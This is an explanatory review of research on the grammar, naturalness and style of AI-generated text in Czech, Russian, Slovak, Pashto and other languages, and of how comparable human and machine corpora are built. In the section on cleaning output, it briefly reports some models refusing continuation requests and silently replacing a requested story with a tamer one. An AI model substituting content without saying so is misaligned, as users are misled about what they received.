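# The quality and style of AI-generated text in languages other than English

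## Languages, text quality and what is known about English

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. People use them for letters, homework and news in many languages besides English. Linguists and computer scientists who study the quality of this machine-generated text look at whether it is correct, whether it reads well, and whether a native speaker would have put it that way. They also study its style, meaning how it differs from human text even where nothing is wrong with it. Nearly all the work on style has used English, and it is still unclear how far the findings hold for other languages. For some languages, the more pressing worry is whether the text is usable at all.

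### How a model comes by a language

Developers train a language model to predict an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web, without teaching it grammar. Its Greek, for example, comes from the Greek in that text and from whatever carries over from languages with more text. The share of each language in the training text therefore matters a good deal, but most developers don't disclose it. Falcon, an open model from 2023, is an exception. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), which compares news text from older and newer models, reproduces Falcon's breakdown: 76% English web pages, 8% web pages in other European languages, and the rest books, conversations, code and technical writing. It lists the breakdowns for Llama, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o as "not disclosed".

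Outsiders fall back on the mix of languages on the web, which depends on whether one counts sites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, counts pages and puts English at about 20% and Chinese at 19%. Neither source measures shares of training text. Common Crawl, the web archive from which developers have built many training sets, says English is overrepresented in its collection, and since December 2024 it has run a project that invites speakers of other languages to help correct this.

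Before training, the developers also have to decide how to split text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A program draws up a fixed list of tokens by finding the strings that recur most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word is usually a single token, while a word from a language that is scarce in the sample is split into several. In agglutinative languages, which build long words by adding endings, the program may also split words in the wrong places. Turkish *evlerimizden*, "from our houses", consists of *ev-ler-imiz-den*, but the tokens may not match those parts. The same content then takes more tokens, and the model sees each useful unit less often. It is hard to say how much this harms the writing, because the languages that are split worst also tend to have the least text.

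After this training, a model is a base model, which only continues text. Before release, developers usually train it further on requests paired with suitable answers and on ratings of competing answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which behaves like an assistant and is the version most people use. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured how this further training affects English text. They gave each model the first 500 or so words of 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, asked for 500 more, and compared these with the author's own next 500. The base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical features at near-human rates. The instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, used present participial clauses ("killing all on board") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as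 *development*, at one and a half to two times the human rate.

A good part of what readers recognise as AI English seems to enter at the tuning stage. If the tuning examples are mostly English, or translations from English, they may carry English preferences into languages such as Czech or Korean. But as Reinhart and colleagues point out, companies do not document the tuning publicly. Without knowing the language mix of the examples, researchers can only test this conjecture by examining the finished models.

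### The 0 to 5 scale of language resources

The amount of digital material a language has is usually measured on a scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), by Joshi, Santy and colleagues at Microsoft Research India. They sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six groups by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added the answers or analyses that a program should learn, and they counted it using two catalogues of datasets, LDC and ELRA. Unlabelled data is plain text, which they measured by the number of Wikipedia pages.

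| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

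Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* that Greek is in class 3 and Pashto in class 1. Greek has some 13 million speakers and Pashto 45 to 55 million. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few tools, however many people speak it. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and the other with 18 million. The first had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues, while the second had 5,500 articles and two entries.

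The scale is rough. It counts every dataset as one, whatever its size, and Wikipedia is a poor proxy for some languages. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3 with Hebrew, probably because a bot wrote most of its very large Wikipedia. The counts are also from 2020, and they describe what exists online in a language, which may not match what a particular model was trained on.

Shortage of text is only part of the problem. Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of the 1,139 categories in a world atlas of grammatical features appear in the poorly supplied languages of classes 0 to 2 but in none of the better-supplied languages of classes 3 to 5. A model that relies on the better-supplied languages gets no examples of these categories from them. As an illustration, they compare two Semitic languages using a 2019 system that matched sentences of the same meaning across languages.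 It failed on 61% of English–Amharic cases and 8% of English–Arabic ones. Amharic has nine of the 549 categories and Arabic has none, but Arabic also has far more text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of grammar from the effect of text supply.

### What "quality" covers

Grammatical correctness is the easiest part of quality to define. A text is correct if its endings agree, its cases are right and its words exist. Fluency is how easily the text reads from one sentence to the next, and a fluent text can still contain a few wrong endings. Naturalness is harder to define. German *Ich hatte eine gute Zeit* follows the English "I had a good time" word for word and is grammatical, but many Germans would sooner say *Es war schön*. Valentini and colleagues say that evaluators have often neglected naturalness in favour of correctness, coherence and relevance.

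Text quality also depends on fit to the register, the variety of language that suits a situation, such as news, fiction or conversation. A German tax notice that addresses the taxpayer with the informal *du* is grammatically correct but badly wrong for its register. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in English with 50 student essays, 50 Wikipedia entries and texts on the same topics from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They counted 27 common function words, the small grammatical words like *the*, *of* and *not*, and used the counts to find the main dimensions along which the texts varied. The human essays and entries separated clearly. With one prompt, ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable on the main dimension. With another they differed, though less than the human ones did.

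The last component is that the text stays in the language the user asked for, which is rarely a problem in English. When a model slips into another language, this is called language confusion. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4 wrote clinical case descriptions in Japanese. The texts often had grammatical mistakes, used the wrong writing system in places, switched language for some expressions and contained names of diseases and drugs that do not exist. For English, the survey cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 made fewer grammatical errors than the human writers. Researchers studying style can more or less assume that the text is correct in English, but not in Pashto.

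### Style as a matter of frequency

This line of research treats style as a set of frequencies. According to Gude and colleagues, any collection of texts can contain any construction, but human and machine collections differ in how often each one occurs. In a test by Reinhart and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o stood out for using the word *tapestry* in 23% of its outputs, regardless of genre. They also trained a classifier to identify whether a text came from a human or one of six models, using only counts of 66 lexical and grammatical features. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and misclassified only 4.2% of the machine texts as human.

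One text therefore shows very little, and a researcher needs many texts and human texts to compare them with. The choice of human texts can change the result. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) test whether machine texts differ from human texts by more than human texts normally differ from each other. They turn each text into a list of 67 feature frequencies and compute the distance between the human and machine collections. They then compare this with the distances between pairs of separate samples drawn repeatedly from the human collection. By this test, the style of all seven instruction-tuned open models differed from that of the human texts in all five English registers, which ranged from BBC news to transcribed conversation. Which model came closest depended on the register, and larger models were not reliably closer.

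### The English baseline

The survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc is the best single summary of what researchers had found by 2025 and of how narrow their evidence was. Of its 44 studies, 40 looked at English. Japanese and Chinese, the next most common languages, had two studies each. Of the four studies that left English out, two were on Japanese, one was on Italian with the early model GPT-2, and one did not name its language. Twenty-five studies used text from GPT-3.5, and 15 used more than one family of models. Only 9 used more than one type of prompt, although changing the wording can alter the output considerably.

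In that literature, machine text has more nouns, determiners (words like *the* and *this*) and adpositions (words like *of* and *in*) than human text, and fewer adjectives and adverbs. It also has fewer first-person pronouns and a more neutral sentiment. Terčon and Dobrovoljc read this as a drift towards formal, impersonal writing. They also report lower lexical diversity (a less varied vocabulary) and more repetition. People who ask whether machine-generated Czech or Korean behaves "like English" are comparing it with these findings.

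Some of these findings rest on little evidence. The evidence that adjectives are scarce comes mainly from two studies, one of scientific texts by GPT-3.5 and one, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, of news from the first generation of Llama. Dentella and colleagues found more adjectives before nouns in ChatGPT's texts, and fewer function words apart from *and*, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus of determiners and adpositions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when three models revised essays, adjectives rose by 57 to 90%, while determiners fell by 25 to 50% and pronouns by 40 to 60%. Revising is a different task from writing afresh, so these figures do not directly refute the earlier findings. All these studies find a preference for nouns and an impersonal tone, but they disagree about determiners and adjectives.

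The survey gives one reason not to assume that these findings apply to other languages. Of the studies it reviews, the one covering the most languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Russian and Urdu) found no evidence that human and machine text differ in their part-of-speech patterns.

Lexical diversity has moved furthest. The commonest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the number of all words ("token" here means a running word, not a model's fragment):

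- *the dog saw the cat and the cat ran*: nine words, six of them different, 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67
- *a dog saw the cat and it ran off*: nine words, all different, 9 ÷ 9 = 1

The ratio falls as a text grows longer, because common words repeat. It also cannot be compared between languages, because in a language with many word endings, each form of the same word counts as a different word. A related measure, entropy, is high when a text uses its words about equally often and low when a few words dominate. In the example, it is about 2.4 bits for the first line and 3.2 for the second.

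Seven of the studies in the survey found machine text less diverse than human text, and two found the opposite. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, also found machine text more diverse. They compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 from eight open models (the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and GPT-oss families) in five English domains, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit answers and stories. The machine texts' average type-token ratio was about two standard deviations above that of the human texts, and their average entropy was about one standard deviation above. To check whether text length explained the difference, they sorted the texts into four length bands. Lexical diversity remained the most useful feature for telling human and machine texts apart in every band.

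Gude and colleagues, however, report in the same year that newer instruction-tuned models are less lexically diverse than New York Times journalists, while the base models of 2023 were more diverse. Both studies include Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, so the disagreement must come partly from what they measured. Shan and colleagues counted words, while Gude and colleagues counted grammatical types of word, such as "transitive verb with a noun phrase as object", in the opening paragraphs of news stories. A text can use many different nouns and verbs but only a few of these types. Results also depend on the model, as a 2023 study in the survey found GPT-3.5 less lexically diverse than human essay writers and GPT-4 more diverse.

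The evidence on 2026 models is more limited. Shan and colleagues ran a smaller check on Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, in which their 14 features distinguished the models' text from human writing 82% and 79% of the time. The figure was 92% or more for seven of the eight open models and 79% for the eighth, GPT-oss-120B. Lexical diversity was still the most informative feature for Gemini but ranked fourth for GPT, where the balance of vowels and consonants and a readability score were more informative. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, found that newer models are becoming more similar in how much their texts vary. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), however, reviews from six recent models formed six separate clusters, with GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2 among those furthest from the human authors. This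 result comes from a type of two-dimensional plot that shows which texts are close together but represents long distances poorly, so the clusters are better evidence than the ranking by distance.

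## Building human and machine corpora that can be compared

To find out whether a model's Czech differs from human Czech, a linguist needs two collections of text that differ as little as possible except in who wrote them. The human side is usually a reference corpus, a collection sampled by a stated design so that others can measure new texts against it. Two collections that match in genre, topic, length and period are called comparable corpora. A bad decision early in building such a pair can undermine the later work.

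Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), linguists at Charles University in Prague, built English and Czech corpora of machine text that can be compared with human writing, described in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*. They gave language models the first 500 words of each human text, asked for a continuation, and kept the rest of the human text for comparison. The English corpus, AI Brown, starts from 500 human texts and has about 27 million running words and punctuation marks. The Czech corpus, AI Koditex, starts from 676 human texts and has 21.5 million. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and range from davinci-002, a base model of the GPT-3 generation, to GPT-4.5 of February 2025.

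### Human texts that no machine wrote

The simplest way to be sure that a person wrote a text is to pick one older than ChatGPT. The English source texts therefore come from BE21, a collection of British writing from around 2021 compiled by the linguist Paul Baker, and the Czech ones from Koditex, which the Czech National Corpus published in 2018. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) also limited the human-written Russian texts to those published before 2022 and confirmed each date in two independent ways.

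The drawback of this protection grows every year, because a corpus from 2021 has none of the topics and phrases that people have picked up since, some of them perhaps from chatbots. Part of any difference between BE21 and the output of a 2026 model may therefore come from the years between them. Kirichenko lists this as a limitation of the Russian corpus, which has no recent human writing because nobody can prove where recent writing came from.

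Researchers who want newer text usually go to the web. FineWeb2 contains text in more than a thousand languages, drawn from Common Crawl with a single automatic recipe. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited its 26.5 million Slovak documents. They had a language model search the metadata for systematic faults and write a search rule for each one it suspected. A native speaker then labelled samples of the documents the rules matched, mixed with random documents, without knowing which were which.

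The largest find was a content farm of 1,408,437 pages on free hosting addresses, which the filters had let through. It made up 5.3% of the documents and, because its pages are long, 12.3% of the words. It was nearly absent before 2022, grew quickly from late 2022 and supplied 38.7% of the Slovak pages in one crawl of 2023, so a sample of that crawl would have been badly contaminated as a corpus of human Slovak. The native speaker marked 14 of 19 sampled farm pages as defective, against 2 of 25 random ones. The labels recorded only whether a text was in Slovak and usable, so they confirm that the farm's pages are poor, but the claim that a machine wrote them rests on the audit's other evidence.

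The same audit found Czech pages labelled as Slovak, about 0.1% of the collection, and others that mixed the two languages. Collections in smaller languages tend to contain more text in the wrong language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a check of 5,000 sampled lines per language from the training texts for Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on one language. Clearly English lines made up at most 0.1% of the sample in nine languages, including French and Hindi, but 1.5% in Swahili. That is little for training a model, but it matters in a study that compares how often machine-written and human-written Swahili slip into English.

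### Keeping translations out

Translated text keeps traces of the language it came from, and much of what is published in a small language is translated. Milička and colleagues dropped every translated text from their Czech sample, partly because some translators might have used machine translation. They also kept only written texts and took one sample per source, so that no author or book would be overrepresented. Koditex records this information for each text, which made the selection possible.

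Web pages rarely come with that information, and recovering it from the text is hard. In 2024, Shamardina and colleagues built CoAT, a collection of 246,000 Russian texts written by humans or by one of 13 generators. Kirichenko reports that a classifier recognised freely generated texts in it with 99% accuracy, paraphrases with 77% and machine translations with only 62%. Guessing between two equally large classes would give 50%. The generators varied with the type of task, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. Still, it makes sense that translations are the hardest to detect, since they take their content and order of ideas from a human original.

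*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that for languages with little data, the quality of machine translation varies widely with the language, subject and translation program. Detectors therefore have no stable signs to learn and often fail on unfamiliar programs. Splitting long texts into chunks made detection more robust in many settings, but results still varied with the subject and program.

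In the Slovak audit, for example, the language model flagged a group of sites, 0.28% of the documents, as a farm of machine translations, but the native speaker found only 1 of 14 sampled pages defective. Nobody could tell from the labels whether the pages were good machine translations or not machine translations at all. A researcher is better off choosing sources that record whether a text is a translation than trying to filter translations out afterwards.

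### When the reference is Wikipedia

For many languages, the local edition of Wikipedia is the richest free source of text. Valentini and colleagues, for instance, took their native Pashto texts from the Pashto edition. Researchers who do this assume that fluent speakers wrote the articles.

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, cleaned every edition except the English one with the kind of methods that developers normally reserve for raw web text. They removed characters from the wrong script, then duplicate and near-duplicate articles. These steps eliminated 29% of all articles and 12% of all characters. The largely bot-written Cebuano edition lost about 80% of its 6.1 million articles, Vietnamese 58% and Swedish 47%. Yorùbá lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles to exact duplication alone, and many of these contained only the Yorùbá word for "reference".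 The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a copy of the English one.

How many resources a language has was a poor guide to these problems. In the two lowest classes of Joshi and colleagues' scale, 113 languages have editions in the best of the four quality groups, which suggests that small communities of careful editors look after them. Duplicates are easier to deal with than machine-translated articles, which Tatariya and colleagues write are hard to handle unless people read them, especially in low-resource languages.

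A Wikipedia article's edit history gives some evidence of whether its text is machine-made. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles across many editions and flagged those that someone had made with Wikipedia's own translation tool, or that accounts with names ending in "bot" had created or mostly edited. It flagged 13% overall, 7% or less in most European editions, and 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106). These figures can err in both directions, because an editor may have thoroughly corrected a flagged translation, and text pasted in from Google Translate leaves no tag.

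Volunteers who know the languages give higher figures. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, people working on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures aren't counts, but they come from people who read the articles.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed to the edition in two decades. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes how people who did not speak the language filled much of it with machine translations containing meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. Within Wikimedia, the recommendation was to close the edition and move any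 remaining content to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions. The reasons included that the edition had no community to look after it and that nonsense text could harm the language.

Editors have also begun to act against machine translation elsewhere. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report from the news site 404 Media that editors had adopted new policies and restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI and whose translations had introduced errors.

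If machine translation produced much of the "human" Swahili in a reference corpus, a model's Swahili will resemble it, and researchers can wrongly conclude that the model writes like a person. Excluding text written after ChatGPT's release doesn't help much, because bots and translation programs were filling small Wikipedia editions long before then. It is safer to remove duplicates, look at each article's history and have a native speaker read a sample before counting anything.

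### Genre, topic and writer

In the Czech and English corpora, the human and machine texts match in genre and topic because the model continues a particular crime novel or tax guide, and the human reference is the next part of the same book. Both texts also start in the middle, so neither has a title or an introduction. However, some of the models were trained on web text collected after 2021, which may have included the source texts, so a good continuation could be partly memorized.

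When human and machine texts come from different sources, the difference in source can account for all the differences found between them. Kirichenko's Russian corpus has 1,882 documents. The 1,079 machine documents, generated by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra, are analytical articles, commercial texts and articles written to rank well in search engines. The 803 human documents are news, fiction, scientific papers, translations and search-engine articles. Search-engine articles are the only genre in both groups, and no source supplied both human and machine texts.

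Kirichenko trained a classifier on 22 features of style and tested it on parts of the corpus that it had not seen. Its median score was 0.997, where the score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A second classifier, given only the platform or model channel each text came from, had a median of 1.0000. With the usual cut-off, however, it typically labelled every human text from an unfamiliar platform as machine-written. The first classifier's high score is therefore weak evidence about style, because it could have relied on any difference between a Russian news site and a model's output.

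The choice of human writers also matters, most visibly for lexical diversity. Most of the studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed found machine text less diverse than human text. *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability* (Fredrick and Craven, 2025) found the opposite when it compared 50 English essays by university students in the United Arab Emirates, mostly native speakers of Arabic or Urdu, with 50 essays on the same questions by GPT-4 Turbo. The students wrote in class under supervision, with 10 minutes to plan and 30 to write. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than the students on type-token ratio (0.69 to 0.61) and on MTLD (118 to 67), which depends less on text length.

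Kirichenko concludes from this contrast that the direction of the difference depends on the human group. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the studies used different models as well as different writers, and GPT-4 has elsewhere been more diverse than GPT-3.5. Writing in a second language may not be the cause. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared ChatGPT with 240 people writing in their first or second language and found no difference in diversity between the human groups. The time limit in Sharjah may have mattered more. Whatever the cause, a study of Turkish that uses newspaper articles and a study of Korean that uses classroom essays could report opposite results even if the languages themselves made no difference.

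### The prompt and its language

A base model continues a text without instructions, but an instruction-tuned model given 500 words of a novel tends to summarise or comment on them. Milička and colleagues therefore added a system prompt, a standing instruction sent with the user's text. It asked the model to continue in the same manner and style for at least five thousand words, and told it that the facts need not be correct.

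The researchers wanted to give the instruction in Czech, but some models did not follow it, so they used an English instruction to continue the Czech text in the same language. Even then, several models sometimes produced English or a mixture of languages. The English instruction made the experiment possible, but it also meant that every tuned model received English text just before generating Czech. Czech users would hardly ever prompt a model this way, and some of the English influence in the output might come from the prompt.

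Valentini and colleagues translated their prompts with Google Translate and checked them by translating them back into English. For German and Spanish, but not for Greek and Pashto, they also asked native speakers to memorise the task and then describe it in their own words, so that the prompt would contain no traces of translation. This last step is worth the effort for a low-resource language, because a machine-translated prompt may contain mistakes that the model then copies.

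The wording of the prompt matters too, even when the language stays the same. Kirichenko gave each of the four models 45 writing tasks in three versions, with a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief that asked the model to avoid the typical features of machine text. Each model wrote every version twice. Kirichenko then used four procedures to measure how machine-like the texts were, and compared texts by the same model on the same task. The table shows how the results changed from the neutral brief to the one that asked the model to avoid machine-like features.

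| Procedure | How it works | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style index | Counts features, with weights fixed beforehand (0–100) | −1.77 points | less machine-like |
| Trained classifier | Uses the same features, with learned weights (0–1) | −0.094 | less machine-like |
| Predictability | Measures how surprising an open Russian model finds the text | +0.114 | less machine-like |
| Judge model | Scores the text by a rubric (0–100) | +0.52 points | more machine-like |

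None of the four confidence intervals includes zero, so each procedure on its own would have given a clear answer. But the effects are small, and some of the procedures are weak. The judge gave 85.9% of the documents one of two scores. The classifier's result covers only the search-engine articles, and the classifier shares its features with the index, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Kirichenko also wrote the details of the last three procedures after seeing the result of the first.

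When Kirichenko removed the features that count headings, lists and other formatting, the index rose by 2.03 points instead of falling, and the classifier's shift almost disappeared. The models seem to have responded to the request by using less formatting, while the rest of their style became slightly more machine-like. The strict editorial brief, by contrast, raised the full index by 3.28 points over the neutral one. A study that uses one prompt measures only one of a model's styles, so researchers should try several wordings and report the results for each separately.

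Milička and colleagues similarly added a set of texts that GPT-3.5 generated with the long system prompt ChatGPT reportedly used at the time. With this prompt, the model refused about 7% of the requests in both languages, compared with under 2% in every other setting. They also had to put the request to continue after the source text, because putting it before the text led to about half as much material and many more refusals.

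Another choice is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most likely next token, and at 1 it samples from the probabilities it predicts. Milička and colleagues ran most models at both settings. In almost every case, the texts written at 1 had at least as varied a vocabulary as those written at 0, so a difference between two models run at different temperatures may come partly from the temperature.

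### Making the lengths equal

Text length affects several measures of style, such as the type-token ratio. The obvious remedy is to give all models the same limit, but companies set such limits in tokens. Milička and colleagues limited the newer models to 4,096 tokens, which gave room for about 3,500 English words but only about 2,500 Czech ones:

- English: 4,096 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 1.17 tokens per word
- Czech: 4,096 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 1.64 tokens per word
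- 3,500 Czech words: 3,500 × 1.64 ≈ 5,700 tokens

A model would need a token limit about 40% higher to write text of the same length in Czech. The limit would probably have to be higher still for agglutinative languages with little training text. The exact figure also depends on the model, since each company has its own list of tokens.

Raising the limit alone would not have made the lengths equal, because most models stopped well before reaching it. The next table shows the size of each model's English and Czech collections at temperature 1, divided by the number of source texts.

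| Model | English words per text | Czech words per text | Czech ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 627 | 418 | 67% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1,173 | 696 | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2,305 | 880 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,240 | 1,494 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,961 | 1,237 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2,416 | 1,797 | 74% |

If the limit determined the length of the texts, the figure in the last column would be about 71%. Gemini's figure is close to that, but Claude 3 Haiku wrote far less Czech than the limit allowed. No model came near the 5,000 words requested in the prompt, and none averaged more than 2,700 in English.

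Researchers can cut all human and machine texts to the same number of words afterwards, but this loses material. The English human references run to about 1,500 words and GPT-4's texts average 627, so a cut at 1,500 would remove most of GPT-4's texts and a cut at 600 would discard more than half of the human writing. Researchers can instead use a measure that works for texts of different lengths. Milička and colleagues compute the type-token ratio in a 100-word window that slides through the text, then take the average.

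Czech has no articles and often uses an ending where English needs a separate word, so a 1,500-word Czech text usually contains more information than an English text of the same length. It is therefore safer to compare machine with human text within each language first, and only then to ask whether the difference between them is larger in Czech than in English.

### Cleaning the output

Many of the chat models' continuations in the two corpora began with a line such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style", and some consisted of an apology for not continuing. Milička and colleagues removed these remarks from the clean version of the corpora so that linguists could count words without them, and kept them in the raw version for research on how the models address users. They left in text where a model had replaced the requested story with a tamer one without saying so, as well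 as quirks such as GPT-3.5's extra blank lines.

Human texts also need cleaning, but their problems differ from those of machine texts. Kirichenko removed reader comments, about 680,000 characters, from 67 of the Russian human documents. Another 124 had words split by hyphens at line ends, 6,955 times in total, mostly in university papers. None of the machine texts had these hyphens, because they were never laid out on pages. Among the machine texts, 99 of DeepSeek's 270 opened by addressing the client who had ordered the article.

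Errors left over from text extraction can teach a classifier the wrong patterns. The program that extracted the human texts had sometimes copied the same sentences twice. An early scan found 97 human documents with many repeated sentences, and 17 remained after repairs. No machine document had any. Kirichenko's classifier had learned to treat uneven similarity between neighbouring sentences, which repetition increases, as a sign of human writing. In a later test that lengthened texts by repeating sentences, 109 of 464 verdicts changed, all to "human".

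Formatting alone reversed the classifier's result for one text by Nemotron, which contained 76 passages in bold. The cleaning program deleted the bold marks before the analysis, but first used them to separate headings from prose. Kirichenko removed the marks from the source file and ran everything again. All 14,485 characters of the cleaned text stayed the same, but some former headings now counted as prose and the number of bold passages fell to zero. All six versions of the classifier that could be used on this text had estimated the probability that a machine wrote it at 0.97 or higher. After the change, their estimates fell to between 0.03 and 0.23.

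This was an extreme case. Across a test panel of 60 documents, changing the formatting marks flipped 2.3% of the verdicts on average. But models format heavily, and old human texts in corpora often have no formatting left, so any study that compares the two should remove formatting from both in the same way and publish the program it used.

### What to do with failed generations

When a model writes at length, the main risks are that it gets stuck repeating the same sentence at temperature 0 or drifts from the topic, style or even language at temperature 1. In English, only the oldest model, davinci-002, had serious trouble, but in Czech the weaker models were largely unusable. Davinci-002 and one version of GPT-3.5 got stuck in loops at temperature 0. Neither the base nor the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, produced usable Czech.

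Milička and colleagues left Llama out of the Czech corpus and put its output in a separate public folder. They kept davinci-002's Czech at temperature 1, although it often reads like nonsense poetry, because they considered it a historical document. Both decisions are reasonable, but they change what "machine-generated Czech" means. Leaving out Llama limits the corpus to models that could write Czech, so an average over it makes the models of 2024 look better than they were.

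Leaving failed outputs in a corpus can also distort its frequency counts. In one Czech text, Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated the word *proti* ("against") so many times that "against against against against" became one of the ten most frequent four-word sequences in a corpus of more than 21 million words and punctuation marks.

Researchers have to set the rule for excluding texts before they look at the output. Milička and colleagues set a minimum length for each language in advance and kept continuations that fell below it after cleaning only in the raw archive. Kirichenko first planned to regenerate every text under 480 words, then noticed that this rule mostly affected texts written under the brief to avoid machine-like features, so it would have removed more texts from one side of the comparison than the other. Kirichenko's final rule was to regenerate only answers under 50 words and to record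 separately how well each text kept to the requested length of 1,200 to 1,800 words.

For a low-resource language, the share of failed texts may be the most important number in the study. If a model produces usable Bashkir in three of ten attempts, a careful analysis of only those three gives little idea of what a Bashkir speaker will get.

### Annotation and licences

To count nouns or subordinate clauses, researchers first have to label every word with its part of speech and its role in the sentence. Milička and colleagues used UDPipe, a program that labels many languages under a shared scheme, Universal Dependencies, so they could count the same categories in English and Czech. However, the program was trained on a different hand-labelled collection for each language and may make more mistakes in one than in the other. Milička and colleagues also warn that other programs may report slightly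 different sizes for the same corpora, because the number of words depends on the tool.

The texts and raw output are free for any use that credits the source, but the annotated version excludes commercial use because UDPipe's licence requires it. The raw files also record the exact model, the settings, the date and, where the company provides them, the token probabilities. These records are useful because companies withdraw their models. Milička and colleagues gave priority to closed models for this reason, and they regret missing the original GPT-3, which is probably lost.

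The Charles University researchers contrast their corpora with Fakecorp, a Slovak collection of about 26 million words and punctuation marks that GPT-4o mini wrote in 2024. Fakecorp's short description names no author and doesn't explain how the texts were generated. Without the prompts and settings, nobody can build a comparable human corpus. The Charles University scripts are public, so linguists with a reference corpus in another language can repeat the procedure on current models.

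## Matched English and Czech corpora

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) built their paired corpora partly to find out whether the style of language models differs more from human style in Czech than in English. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, they use multidimensional analysis, which places each text on a handful of broad dimensions of style, to compare the machine continuation with what the human author wrote next. The linguist Douglas Biber published the English version of this method in 1988.

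### How multidimensional analysis works

Grammatical features tend to come in groups. A novel usually has many past-tense verbs and many third-person pronouns, because it tells what happened to other people, and a contract has few of either. If a machine's version of the novel lacks both, it has become less narrative, and it would be misleading to report this as two separate differences. Multidimensional analysis finds such groups in four steps, which the Czech National Corpus lists in *Multidimensional analysis of Czech*:

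1. Researchers collect a corpus with as many kinds of text as possible.
2. They choose features that a program can recognise, such as passives or questions, and count them in every text.
3. They run a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for features whose frequencies rise and fall together across the texts. It reduces the long list of features to a few dimensions and gives each feature a loading, a number that shows how strongly it belongs to a dimension and at which end.
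4. They look at the features with the strongest loadings, decide what these have in common and name the dimension accordingly.

The names in the last step are a matter of judgment. Once the dimensions exist, a program can score any new text on each of them from its feature counts.

Biber counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers and identified six dimensions. Cvrček, Komrsková and colleagues, in *From extra- to intratextual characteristics*, had little earlier work on Czech to build on, so they designed the corpus and the feature list themselves. They identified eight dimensions. Their corpus, Koditex, has about 9 million words in 45 classes of text, including crime novels, administrative texts, Facebook posts and private conversations. Milička and colleagues report 137 Czech features. Marklová, Buchmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Register in Czech*, report 122 for the same eight dimensions,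 perhaps because they did not count features that were dropped during the analysis.

Three of the dimensions show what the scores mean:

- **Involved or informational** (English, dimension 1). Conversation is at the involved end, with many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs like *think* and *assume*. Dense expository prose, with its nouns and long words, is at the other.
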